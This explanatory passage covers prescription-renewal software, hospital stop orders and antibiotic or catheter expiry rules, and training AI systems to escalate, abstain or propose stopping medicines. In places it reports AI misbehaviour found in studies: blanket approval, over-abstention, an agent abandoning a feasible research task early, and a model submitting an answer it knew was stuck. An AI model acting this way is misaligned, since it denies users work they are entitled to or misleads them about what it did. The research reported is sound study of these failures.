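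More reasoning time doesn't obviously help. In the NHS test, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower on its high reasoning setting than on its medium one, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Missing data looks like a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues hid important facts in another 76 cases and let each model ask up to three questions. The same three models got the whole decision right in only 2.6% to 7.9% of cases. These cases came from Korean and Japanese guidelines, so the hidden facts may not explain the whole drop. But the task resembles a renewal interview, in which the software has to work out what the patient hasn't mentioned.

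Missing data also complicates the main finding of the NHS test. Normand and colleagues attribute 153 of the 178 failures to poor reasoning about context, six times as many as they attribute to factual errors. Yet the records often didn't contain the context. The system advised starting insulin urgently for a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been getting it from a hospital clinic. It also had no access to any notes about what frail patients wanted from their treatment. A better model might have suspected that information was missing, but it couldn't have known what was in the notes.

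Every model in these tests was allowed to recommend stopping a medicine, so the tests can't show what happens when a system has no way to stop one. They do show that permission isn't enough to make a model recommend stopping when it should. The NHS system, for example, could have recommended stopping the 75-year-old woman's omeprazole but didn't. In cases like hers, hospital notes and a direct question about why the patient takes each drug are likely to help more than permission to stop it. Nobody has yet tested this by giving one model the same patients with and without the notes, the question and the permission.

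## Expiry dates, stop orders and required re-decisions

A model that overlooks an unneeded medicine does less harm if the order soon expires unless someone renews it. Hospitals have long applied this idea to urinary catheters and antibiotics, which patients often need for only a few days but staff can easily let continue for longer. Their experience shows how much a new rule can achieve without changing who makes the decisions.

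### Four designs

| Design | How it works | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | Treatment runs for a set term, and continuing it takes a renewal with a stated reason | It ends |
| Automatic stop | Someone sets the last day at the start and expects no renewal | It ends |
| Required choice | A clinician must pick "continue" or "stop" | Depends on a separate rule |
| Separate reviewer | A second person or program looks only for reasons to stop | It continues |

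Hospitals tend to call both automatic stops and expiry dates "stop orders". An automatic stop suits treatment of known length, such as a day of antibiotics around an operation, while an expiry date suits treatment that may well need to continue. A required choice needs a fallback if nobody answers, because a clinician who doesn't open the chart won't see the question. Defaults influence people strongly, so the fallback could matter more than the question.

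Prescriptions already expire, but software that only decides whether to continue a medicine weakens that safeguard if it can both renew the prescription and supply the reason. A reason such as "for her stomach" would then keep a patient on omeprazole indefinitely. One remedy is to let the software renew only up to an end date set by a clinician, which only a clinician can change. The physician visits that Utah has proposed for some higher-risk drugs would work similarly.

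### Urinary catheters

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder, and each extra day with one adds to the risk of infection. *Reducing Unnecessary Urinary Catheter Use* (2013), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes four steps to removing one in most hospitals. The catheter stays in until a physician notices it, realises that the patient no longer needs it and writes an order to remove it, and a nurse then takes it out.

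A reminder prompts the first two steps but is easy to ignore. A stop order makes removing the catheter the default after a set time, or once the patient no longer meets agreed criteria. Some stop orders let nurses remove it on their own authority, which skips the physician's three steps. Some nurses are uneasy about doing this.

*Reducing unnecessary urinary catheter use* (Meddings, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) pooled 11 studies and found 53% fewer infections per 1,000 catheter-days with a reminder or stop order (95% confidence interval 36% to 70%). This probably overstates the effect of the reminders and stop orders, because five of the studies also tried to reduce the number of catheters that staff inserted. If the risk of infection were the same every day, removing catheters sooner would prevent infections without changing the number per catheter-day. So either the later days are much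 riskier than the early ones, or something else improved at the same time.

The same review found that stop orders shortened catheter use by a statistically significant amount and that reminders did not. The estimated effect of reminders was about four times as large (1.54 standard deviations against 0.37) but much less certain, so the comparison doesn't settle which works better.

A randomised trial in three Ontario hospitals gives a cleaner test. It compared usual care with prewritten orders to remove a urinary catheter if the patient didn't meet set criteria for keeping it. Among 692 patients, the stop orders cut unnecessary catheter use by an average of 1.69 days and total use by 1.34 days. Urinary infections developed in 19.0% of patients with stop orders and 20.2% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. According to an editor's note in *Automatic stop orders reduced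 duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*, infection data were available for fewer than 80% of patients. As in the deprescribing trials, the evidence that treatment stopped sooner was stronger than the evidence that patients fared better.

There is less research on wrong stops, in which staff remove a catheter that the patient still needs. In the Ontario trial, staff had to put the catheter back in 8.6% of the stop-order group and 7.0% of the usual-care group, a difference that could again be due to chance. AHRQ reports that only four of the 14 earliest studies of reminders and stop orders gave figures for reinsertion, and that none of the next 12 reported data on possible harm to patients.

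NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital group, also ran a randomised trial. Its entry in Veeva's trial registry, *Clinical decision support to reduce catheter associated urinary tract infections*, describes a comparison between catheter orders that expire after 48 hours unless someone acts and orders that don't expire. No results appear to have been published, but in April 2023 the group adopted a two-day limit for all short-term catheter orders and a three-day limit for long-term ones.

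NewYork-Presbyterian's *Executing Strategic Change* calls the result at its Columbia campus a major milestone. The ratio of actual to predicted infections fell from 1.05 in 2022 to 1.03 in the first ten months of 2023, against a target of 0.69. But a planning document in the same file gives 1.02 for the first ten months of 2022, so the ratio did not improve between the same months of the two years. This doesn't show that expiry failed, because some patients in the trial already had expiring orders before the change. The ratio can also stay flat while total infections fall, because predicted infections depend partly on catheter-days.

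Meddings (2013), in *Interventions to reduce urinary catheter use*, discusses a hospital where a simple reminder worked well. Nurses and doctors there already talked at each patient's bedside every day, and the reminder became part of that conversation. Where staff don't have such conversations, Meddings expects a stop order that requires action to work better than a reminder alone.

### Antibiotics that end too late or too early

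Public Health Ontario's *Automatic Stop Orders* describes rules that add an end date when the prescriber hasn't specified one, typically five or seven days for an infection. Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy* that a 72-hour stop date for two powerful antibiotics at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children reduced the share of courses that lasted more than 72 hours from 44% to 38%. The reduction was modest, but many of the remaining long courses may have been necessary.

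Stop dates have also ended treatment that patients still needed. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) studied a hospital where doctors usually ordered antibiotics for three days and had to renew them before the third. Staff put reminder stickers on the paper charts, but the doctors were ordering by computer, which gave no reminder. Over three months, 83% of the junior doctors surveyed saw at least one gap in antibiotic treatment because of a late renewal. That figure doesn't show how many patients missed doses.

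Later systems added safeguards against accidental stops. At one children's hospital that tightened its rules on antibiotic orders, specialists in antibiotic use had to prompt a reorder for 7.3% of orders. Only three orders (0.07%) still ended by accident with missed doses, and no patient was harmed. Some of the prompted orders might have been renewed anyway, but prompts outnumbered accidental stops by about a hundred to one, so an expiry rule without these specialists could be much more dangerous.

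A warning before an automatic stop has to reach someone. Under the policy at Floyd, a US hospital, an alert appears from 48 hours before the stop, but only when someone opens the patient's chart. *Stop in Time* reports that some newborn units gave no warning and still saw no increase in adverse events. However, infection soon after birth is uncommon, so an early stop would have endangered few of those babies.

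A good stop date falls just after the information needed for the decision arrives. *Successful establishment and five-year sustainability of a neonatal-specific antimicrobial stewardship program* describes a newborn unit that checked three years of blood cultures and found that positive cultures took an average of 22.9 hours to grow an organism. The unit set the stop at 48 hours, let doctors opt out, and sent them a daily alert in case they had forgotten. A 90-day renewal date is not timed to any new information the clinician is about to receive.

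### Required choices and separate reviewers

*Reduction of unnecessary antibiotic days* describes a newborn intensive care unit whose record system couldn't stop antibiotics automatically. The unit required doctors to enter an end date themselves and to justify unusually long courses in the notes. Between 24 and 48 hours after treatment began, a pharmacist also asked in person on the ward round why the baby was taking the antibiotic and for how long.

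Lenox Hill Hospital in New York let a separate team of antibiotic specialists withdraw a drug when ordinary feedback hadn't resolved the problem. The prescribing team got notice and could appeal. *Reaching high-hanging fruit in antimicrobial stewardship* (Khan, Krichavets and Feldmesser, 2024) describes the policy and reports how often the prescribing team, after getting notice, stopped the drug itself within 24 hours.

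Another hospital let doctors start restricted drugs provisionally, but infectious-disease specialists had to order any longer treatment. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* reports that 43 orders ended at the provisional stage and that a review found no patient whose infection worsened as a result. With only 43 orders, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as about 7%. The arrangement is nearly the reverse of Utah's, because continuing required more expertise than starting.

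### Stopped medicines that pharmacies still dispense

If a clinician stops a prescription only in her own records, the pharmacy may still have an active copy with refills left and keep dispensing the medicine. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medicines that clinicians had stopped. Another study, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *Yes Another Voice for Medication e-Discontinuation* (2017), found 1.5%, but it counted only the medical practice's own pharmacy. When its researchers read the charts of selected patients on high-risk drugs, they found potential harm in 12% of cases.

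Doctors often assume that their software notifies the pharmacy when they stop a drug. Some have typed "stop" instructions into the text of a new prescription for the pharmacist to find. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million electronic prescriptions for such instructions to show the need for a proper cancellation message.

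That message, called *CancelRx*, travels over the Surescripts network. Some pharmacies' software can match it to the original prescription and block further supplies automatically. Surescripts removed a financial barrier to its use in 2017, according to *CancelRx implementation*. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites two studies in which 92.4% and 93% of cancellations succeeded.

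The remaining 7% or so are a particular problem for renewal software that relies on pharmacy records, where the stopped drug still looks active. The software could escalate whenever it receives a cancellation message, but that wouldn't help when the message never arrived. An expiry date gives some protection, since a prescription with no refills left needs no cancellation, but that protection is lost if the software then renews the prescription.

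### When re-decisions become routine

Clinicians who face the same question every few days may stop thinking about it. At NewYork-Presbyterian's Columbia campus, physicians were already supposed to assess the need for each catheter daily, and nurses were supposed to do so every shift. The hospital's analysis listed failure to think critically during these reviews among the causes of its catheter problem.

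Research on computer warnings supports the objection. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were probably correct, but people learn to dismiss a warning that is usually wrong. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder as they received more reminders per visit and as more of those reminders were repeats.

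Making an alert harder to dismiss can work, but it can also delay necessary treatment. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported on a trial of an alert that almost blocked doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that increases its effect. Doctors abandoned the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with about 14% in the comparison group. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had experienced such delays.

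More informative prompts can change decisions without blocking them. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) tested prompts that estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection. Across 59 hospitals and 127,403 patients, the prompts reduced the use of broad antibiotics by 17.4% compared with routine efforts. Those decisions concerned which antibiotic to start, but a renewal prompt could be similarly specific, for example by showing "Started in intensive care; no current reason on file" instead of "Continue omeprazole?"

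Henry Ford Health in Detroit blocked unnecessary urine tests for patients with catheters. It made exceptions harder to get by letting doctors override the block only if a medical director reviewed the case and approved. Suleyman, Shallal and colleagues (2026) evaluated the block in *Changing the culture of urine culturing*, and AONL's *EMR 'hard stop' reduces CAUTI rates* reports 86% fewer catheter infections. Hospitals diagnose these infections with the same tests, so part of the drop may be infections that nobody tested for.

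Careful, infrequent reviews can work better than quick, frequent ones. Suppose a patient stops needing a medicine at a random time. The next review is on average half an interval away, and each review that misses the problem adds a full interval. If a quick review every 90 days catches the problem 25% of the time, an average of three reviews will miss it before one catches it, so the medicine continues for an average of 3.5 × 90 = 315 days too long. A yearly review that catches it 80% of the time reduces the average delay to 0.75 × 365, or about 274 days, with about a quarter as many interruptions. The advantage may be larger in practice, because quick reviews of the same sparse notes may all miss the same problem.

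### Matching the design to the medicine

How often to require a decision depends on the cost of each one and on how quickly harm builds up without it. Let K be the cost of a re-decision: the reviewer's time, plus the chance that a needed medicine lapses multiplied by the harm of the lapse. Let λ be the daily chance that the patient's reason for the medicine ends, and h the daily harm of taking it without a reason. If reviews always catch the problem, an interval of T days costs roughly

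K/T + λhT/2

per day. This is lowest when T = √(2K/(λh)).

With invented values of K = 1, λ = 0.001 and h = 0.05, the best interval is 200 days. If each re-decision also has a 3% chance of causing a lapse that does 100 units of harm, K rises from 1 to 4 and the best interval doubles to 400 days. But waiting that long may be unsafe for a blood thinner, where h is high because taking it without a reason can cause serious bleeding. It is better to prevent the lapse by continuing the supply briefly while someone chases the overdue review. That lowers K, so reviews can be more frequent.

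The table applies the four designs to the 82-year-old's omeprazole and to apixaban, a blood thinner that another patient takes long-term to prevent a stroke.

| Design | Omeprazole | Apixaban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | A good fit if the renewal must name a current reason, such as daily aspirin, and a clinician handles the taper when there is none | Dangerous unless a short further supply covers a late review |
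| Automatic stop | Best set in intensive care, before she went home; after two years, a sudden stop may cause heartburn | Wrong for long-term use, though suitable for a short course after an operation |
| Required choice | Useful at a yearly visit, with the discharge summary at hand | Useful at a scheduled visit, if the supply continues until someone chooses |
| Separate reviewer | A pharmacist could search for long-term users and review them in batches | A good fit: the reviewer looks for bleeding, failing kidneys or a reason that has ended, and a physician decides |

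Reviewer time limits the last design most. A pharmacist can't spend the 97 minutes of an OPERAM review on everyone who takes omeprazole, so she would have to start with the patients most likely to benefit. Software could do the first search, but a second copy of the renewal model would be a poor choice if it used the same records and missed the same problems. Someone who looks only for reasons to stop will raise some weak ones. Unless the drug is causing immediate danger, the reviewer should pass her findings to a clinician who can weigh them against the reasons to continue.

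## Training a system to recognise when to stop

Training could reduce how often the software misses a stop, while an expiry date or a second reviewer catches the miss afterwards. Developers can act on four of the five premises in the argument that the software will miss stops, but the fifth depends on people the model doesn't control.

| Premise | Change to the training |
| --- | --- |
| The system can complete only continuations | Add "propose a stop" as an action with its own reward |
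| Its reward favours continuing or agreeing with reviewers | Weight each error by the harm it does |
| Missed stops rarely produce a signal | Add paired cases, expert labels and randomly reviewed approvals |
| The system lacks information that would reveal a reason to stop | Reward it for asking, or for passing the case on |
| Nobody else reliably judges when to stop | None |

### Ending as an action

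A continuation-only system can't stop a medicine, but it could flag one that should probably be stopped and give the physician the reason. She would then have a specific claim to check, rather than having to find the problem herself as she would with a plain escalation. The developer can also reward the system when the claim proves right.

A system needs guidance on when to stop as well as the option to do so. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, while telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40. With the second instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks. Average helpfulness hardly fell, but every task contained a risk,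 so the experiment can't show how often the same instructions would make a model abandon a safe task.

To reward ending properly, a developer needs to know what ending is worth. The theory of *optimal stopping* compares the value of ending now with the value of continuing, which includes the chance to stop later:

value now = the larger of (value of ending) and (next period's benefit or harm + expected value after that)

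The calculation starts at the last decision and works backwards. Suppose a patient has just started an antidepressant. Side effects over the first two months will do her 2 units of harm, after which she will know whether the drug works. There is a 40% chance that it does. Another year on the drug brings 10 units of benefit if it works and 8 units of harm if it doesn't. At two months, the best choice is to continue if the drug works and stop if it doesn't, which is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 on average. Continuing today is therefore worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is better than the 0 from stopping now.

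If nobody would stop the drug at two months, continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 − 2 = −2.8, and she should stop it today. So a system that assumes somebody will stop the drug later can badly overestimate the value of renewing it.

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a stopping rule on a similar comparison. As an agent reasons, a small added component gives a probability of stopping at each checkpoint. If the probabilities at three checkpoints are 20%, 50% and 100%, the agent stops at the first 20% of the time, at the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and at the third the remaining 40%. Training adjusts the probabilities to raise the average score, which is discounted for longer reasoning. This works because researchers can record the whole chain of reasoning and score the action the agent would have taken had it stopped at each checkpoint, whereas a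 patient's record shows what happened under only one course of treatment.

### Options and how they end

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe a course of action that lasts for some time, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call an *option*. An option has a set of situations in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition, usually written β, which gives the probability of ending it in each situation. For the 82-year-old's omeprazole, the option may begin when a critically ill patient is at risk of bleeding, the policy is a daily dose, and β should be 1 once the risk has gone. She went home with a daily dose to take but no condition for stopping it.

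Developers would like a system to learn β, the probability of ending the current option, from its reward, but a well-known method called option-critic does this badly. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) explains that option-critic compares the current option with the best one available. The current option can never be better than the best, so the comparison never favours continuing, and training can only raise β. It drifts towards 1, at which point the system chooses afresh at every step.

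The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, which *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes as the margin by which another option must beat the current one to replace it. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), a deliberation cost made options last longer, and an agent moving through a maze-like game ended them mainly at intersections. The margin acts like C, the cost of switching in the earlier rule for changing course. If the developer sets the margin higher than the true cost of switching, the excess is b, and the developer has trained a status quo bias into the system.

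A single margin would suit medicines poorly, since coming off a sedative is much harder than coming off a stool softener. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead learns a margin for each combination of situation and option. *The Termination Critic* (2019) separates the decision to end an option from the reward and favours endings that make the option's result predictable. Predictability is a doubtful goal for prescriptions, because keeping a patient on the same tablet indefinitely would also be very predictable.

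### Cases that differ in one fact

A system trained on ordinary records may learn the wrong cue. If most patients who stopped omeprazole were over 80, it could learn to propose stopping the drug for old people whether or not they need it. Training on paired cases helps because the system can't use age to tell the two patients apart. For example, two women of 82 have identical records except that one takes aspirin every day. The system has to continue omeprazole for the woman who takes aspirin and propose stopping it for the other.

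In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of conversations to teach a small model when a doctor has asked a patient enough questions. They started from simulated conversations covering 1,233 diagnosis problems and found points where one answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the right decision was to stop asking. They then replaced the last question and answer with a less useful one, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis fell below 30% and the right decision was to continue. The model also learned from written explanations of each decision.

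Without the pairs, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. On skin problems, which were absent from the training data, that version did worse than asking a fixed number of questions, while the version trained with pairs and explanations did better.

The evidence for training on pairs is stronger than the evidence for adding explanations, which may have hurt as well as helped. When tested directly on telling the paired conversations apart, the original model was right 57% of the time, the model trained on pairs alone 85%, and the model trained on pairs and explanations 66%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 85% partly reflects overfitting, but their supporting test used only about 30 conversations.

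A renewal system can learn from a pair of training examples only about facts it receives. If the two women differ only in a hospital note that the software never receives, it should be trained to ask or escalate in both cases.

### Labels from doctors and from random reviews

Existing prescriptions are the easiest source of answers for training data. *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which medicines hospital patients had received. Doctors had prescribed an average of 23 medicines to each patient, all of whom had spent time in critical care. GPT-4 listed 86, and Llama 3 listed 151, almost every candidate, which looks more like a tendency to approve whatever is proposed than a clinical judgement. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

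Zhao and colleagues then trained the older Llama 2 to judge each medicine separately. The model received the patient's diagnoses, procedures, notes and previous visit, along with one candidate medicine, and answered "yes" or "no". Each medicine had its own small set of trained adjustments. The average list fell to 24 medicines, and the F1 score rose to 0.63, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4. The list was now about the right length, but doctors had not prescribed 36% of the medicines the trained model recommended.

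The one-medicine-at-a-time design suits renewals, but the labels are unsuitable because they record what doctors prescribed, including anything they should have stopped. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real prescriptions contain errors and biases. The most useful part of the clinical notes was the list of medicines the patient was taking on admission, so the model may have reduced overprescribing partly by learning that patients tend to get what they already take. A renewal system that learned this pattern from its data would have a status quo bias.

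Expert labels avoid this if the experts review the case afresh with the full record and say whether the medicine should continue. A thorough review can take over an hour, so a developer has to choose which cases to send them. Sending only escalated cases would leave the system with *one-sided feedback*, as described earlier. Sending a random sample of approvals as well provides the missing feedback.

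If experts review some groups of requests at a higher rate than others, training should weight each reviewed case by the number of requests it represents. Suppose experts review 2% of the requests that look safest and 20% of the rest. Each reviewed case then gets a weight of 50 in the first group and 5 in the second. A single missed stop among the safest-looking requests counts as 50, so the estimates will vary widely until experts have reviewed many of those requests.

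### Weighting errors by harm

Most training treats every error alike. *Cost-weighted training* counts an error more heavily if it does more harm. In the example of 1,000 renewals, a missed stop cost 20 units and an escalation cost 1. Escalating a medicine that should stop therefore saves 19 units, while escalating one that should continue wastes 1. A developer can build this in by counting every case that should stop 19 times. A request with an 8% chance of being a mistake then gets a score of

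(19 × 0.08) / (19 × 0.08 + 0.92) = 62%

and the system escalates it at an ordinary cut-off of 50%.

That 62% is no longer a probability. An operator who treats it as one and applies the 5% escalation threshold counts the harm twice, once in the training weights and again in the threshold. Even the 600 safest requests, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake, now score 16%, so the system would escalate all 1,000. The developer should weight the training or move the threshold, but not both.

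Language models can learn to calculate for themselves when to escalate a decision. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Stating the penalties in the prompt and letting the model reason at length raised this to 79%. Fine-tuning on worked calculations raised it to 100%, even on film recommendations, which the model had not seen in training.

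When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% because the model made one up. It had learned to calculate with costs but not to judge its own reliability. A renewal system has no reliable figure for the chance that a particular woman still needs omeprazole, and estimating that chance is most of its task.

### Abstaining and asking

*Selective prediction* lets a system answer only the cases it is confident about and pass on the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The same 1,000 renewals illustrate the trade-off between the two.

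| Approve if the chance of a mistake is at most | Coverage | Missed stops among approvals | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 8% | 90% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 40% | 98% | 62 | 6.3% |
| Any | 100% | 80 | 8.0% |

In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv described a way to pick the cut-off so that, with high probability, selective risk stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and new cases resemble the old ones. Correct labels would be hard to get for a renewal system without expert review.

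Ordinary training can teach a model almost never to abstain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions under two rewards. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer, and abstentions soon fell almost to zero. The second gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, where the model could consult retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong under the first reward, and 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong under the second. Errors fell by about half, while accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. A renewal system rewarded only for approvals that reviewers accept is in much the same position as the model under the first reward.

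Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* that tests of agents have a similar flaw, because they score whether an agent finishes a task and ignore whether it should have gone ahead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that 17 models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should carry out but abstained correctly on only 59% of those they should decline. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. Developers can evidently improve abstention, but models don't necessarily get better at it as they get better at carrying out tasks.

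Asking a question can be better than abstaining, since the answer may settle the case. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on database and programming tasks that lacked essential information. The model earned 0.3 for a question about something that was missing and lost 0.1 for a pointless or repeated one, with a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Ignoring that further reward, if p is the chance that a question addresses a real gap, the expected reward is positive when 0.3p > 0.1(1 − p), so the model should ask whenever p is above 25%. After training on one kind of task, it asked better questions on both kinds. Only 30 tasks of each kind were available for testing, but the transfer is encouraging for a system that must question patients about many different drugs.

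A system that checks whether it should stop also has to act on what it finds. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

### A graph of guidelines and a fixed policy

Tests by Wang and colleagues showed frontier models struggling with complete medication decisions for older people. The team also built ATLAS, a system for making these decisions, in August 2026. ATLAS stores guidelines as a graph that links drugs to diseases, risks, monitoring and alternatives. For each patient, it keeps the links that apply, drops those that don't, and marks those that depend on a missing fact. It treats unreported facts as unknown, so if aspirin isn't mentioned, it doesn't assume the patient isn't taking it. It asks first about the missing fact that could have the most serious consequences.

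The rest of the system is a policy that checks for dangers before benefits. To write it, Wang and colleagues ran a group of software agents through 39 practice cases three times each, allowing one, two or three questions. They then condensed the 117 consultations into a table of rules. The finished system uses no language model when it advises on a patient.

On the 201 cases from those earlier tests, ATLAS got the whole decision right 92% of the time, against 38% for the best language model. Without the step that fits the graph to the patient, its score fell to 20% and more than half of its recommendations were unsafe. When ATLAS had to find hidden facts by asking questions, it got only 24% of decisions entirely right, still three times the best language model's score.

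In the blind comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the clinicians preferred ATLAS in 28 of the 40 cases and Gemini in 5. This is better evidence than the 92%, because in the automated tests the guidelines supplied both the graph and the correct answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of having the guidelines as a graph. On simpler cases about a single disease, ATLAS beat Gemini by only 1.5 points.

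For prescription renewals, the most useful part of this approach is probably how it treats unknown facts. A system built this way would flag that the reason for the 82-year-old's omeprazole is missing and request it before approving the renewal. Somebody would still have to supply the reason, and the patient doesn't know it.

### Learning from treatments that ended

Hospital records contain many thousands of decisions to end treatment, which makes them attractive training data for reinforcement learning. In 2017 Niranjani Prasad and colleagues used intensive care records to learn when to take patients off a ventilator. Their reward penalised extra time on the machine, unstable vital signs and having to put the breathing tube back, so it discouraged stopping either too late or too early. In 2022 William Bolton and colleagues used a related approach to estimate how patients would fare if their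 antibiotics were stopped or continued on a given day.

Researchers cannot try an untested policy on patients, so they evaluate it *offline*, using records of what doctors did. A common method gives weight only to patients whose doctors happened to make the same choices as the policy. If doctors agree with the policy on 80% of days, about 11% of patients still match after ten daily decisions, and if they agree on half the days, only about 0.1% do. A large database can therefore contain very little evidence about a policy that differs much from current practice, such as one that stops medicines more often than doctors do.

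Doctors' unrecorded reasons add a bias that more records won't remove. If doctors stop antibiotics when a patient looks well but don't record that reason, stopping will seem to cause the recovery that prompted it. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned about both problems in their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Training a system to decide on prescription renewals would be even harder than training one for ventilation, because a failed removal of a breathing tube usually shows within days, while the harm from an unneeded tablet may take years to appear.

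### Systems that stop too much

A reward for stopping can make a system stop too often. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount r that the researchers varied. If p is the chance of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if p − (1 − p) > r, so a model should answer when p is above (1 + r)/2.

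| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if p is above | Granite 2B said "I don't know" | Qwen 4B said "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When abstaining earned −0.5, guessing at random among four options earned the same on average, so neither model abstained. When abstaining earned 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. It had been right 47% of the time before training, so answering everything would have earned about −0.06 per question. A model with little idea which of its answers are right does best under that reward by always abstaining. Qwen could evidently tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. The test used only about 100 questions, though the jump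 in Granite's abstentions is far too large to be chance.

A renewal system that can't tell which patients should stop would behave like Granite, switching from approving nearly everything to escalating nearly everything as the reward for escalating rises.

Training labels can also make a model decline too often. Wei and colleagues tested a method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed. After this training, and without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 7B answered 9.8% of questions correctly and 11.3% wrongly, and declined the rest. With the three-way reward, it answered a similar share wrongly, 12.9%, but nearly twice as many correctly.

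Agents can also end feasible work early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had a whole research project to complete. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but run no experiments. It then wrote that it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction.

To avoid this, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave no reward for abstaining in *Bench2Robust*. They trained a small Qwen3 model on customer-service tasks with failing tools. In some tasks a retry could work, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in the rest neither would work and it should escalate. The reward function penalised repeated identical calls, and instructions during training explained when to give up. Training raised success on tasks with failing tools from 20.1% to 26.4%, or to 40.8% when the model also received notes on which failures were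 recoverable. But the researchers scored only solvable tasks, so these gains don't show whether the agent learned to stop at the right time.

### Penalties, budgets and calibration

The simplest way to limit needless stops is to penalise each one, as the deliberation cost and the 0.1 deduction for a pointless question do. The penalty should match the real burden of stopping, which for a renewal includes the physician's time and the chance that the patient runs out of tablets while waiting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also considers how often the more capable reviewer would get the case right, since escalating to an unreliable reviewer helps less. It leaves out the effort already spent, so that sunk costs don't affect the decision.

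A developer can directly limit how often a system stops wrongly. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a monitor to abort programming runs that are likely to fail. The developer sets the maximum share of runs that would have succeeded that the monitor may abort, and it catches as many failing runs as it can within that limit. The monitor also waits until a run is partly complete, because the early steps are hard to judge. With a 5% limit, a renewal system could needlessly escalate up to 46 of the 920 sound requests in the earlier example.

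Operators may prefer to cap total escalations, because the total determines physicians' workload. But the cap can bring back the original problem. If physicians can take only 100 of the 1,000 requests, even a system that ranks them perfectly by risk will escalate 50 of the 80 that should stop and approve the other 30.

Penalties and thresholds work as intended only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and task they tested, and they prove that any consistent error in confidence raises the expected cost. Suppose the renewal system should escalate whenever it is less than 95% sure that continuing is right. If it is overconfident by 5 points, it treats the 300 requests at 92% as though they were at 97%, and fails to escalate 24 more requests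 that should be stopped. If it is underconfident by 5 points, it treats the 600 requests at 99% as though they were at 94%, and escalates all 1,000 requests.

An operator can correct errors like these by comparing the system's confidence with expert labels, but the correction may not last. Doctors change what they prescribe, and a system that covers new drugs will be used for patients unlike those in its training data.

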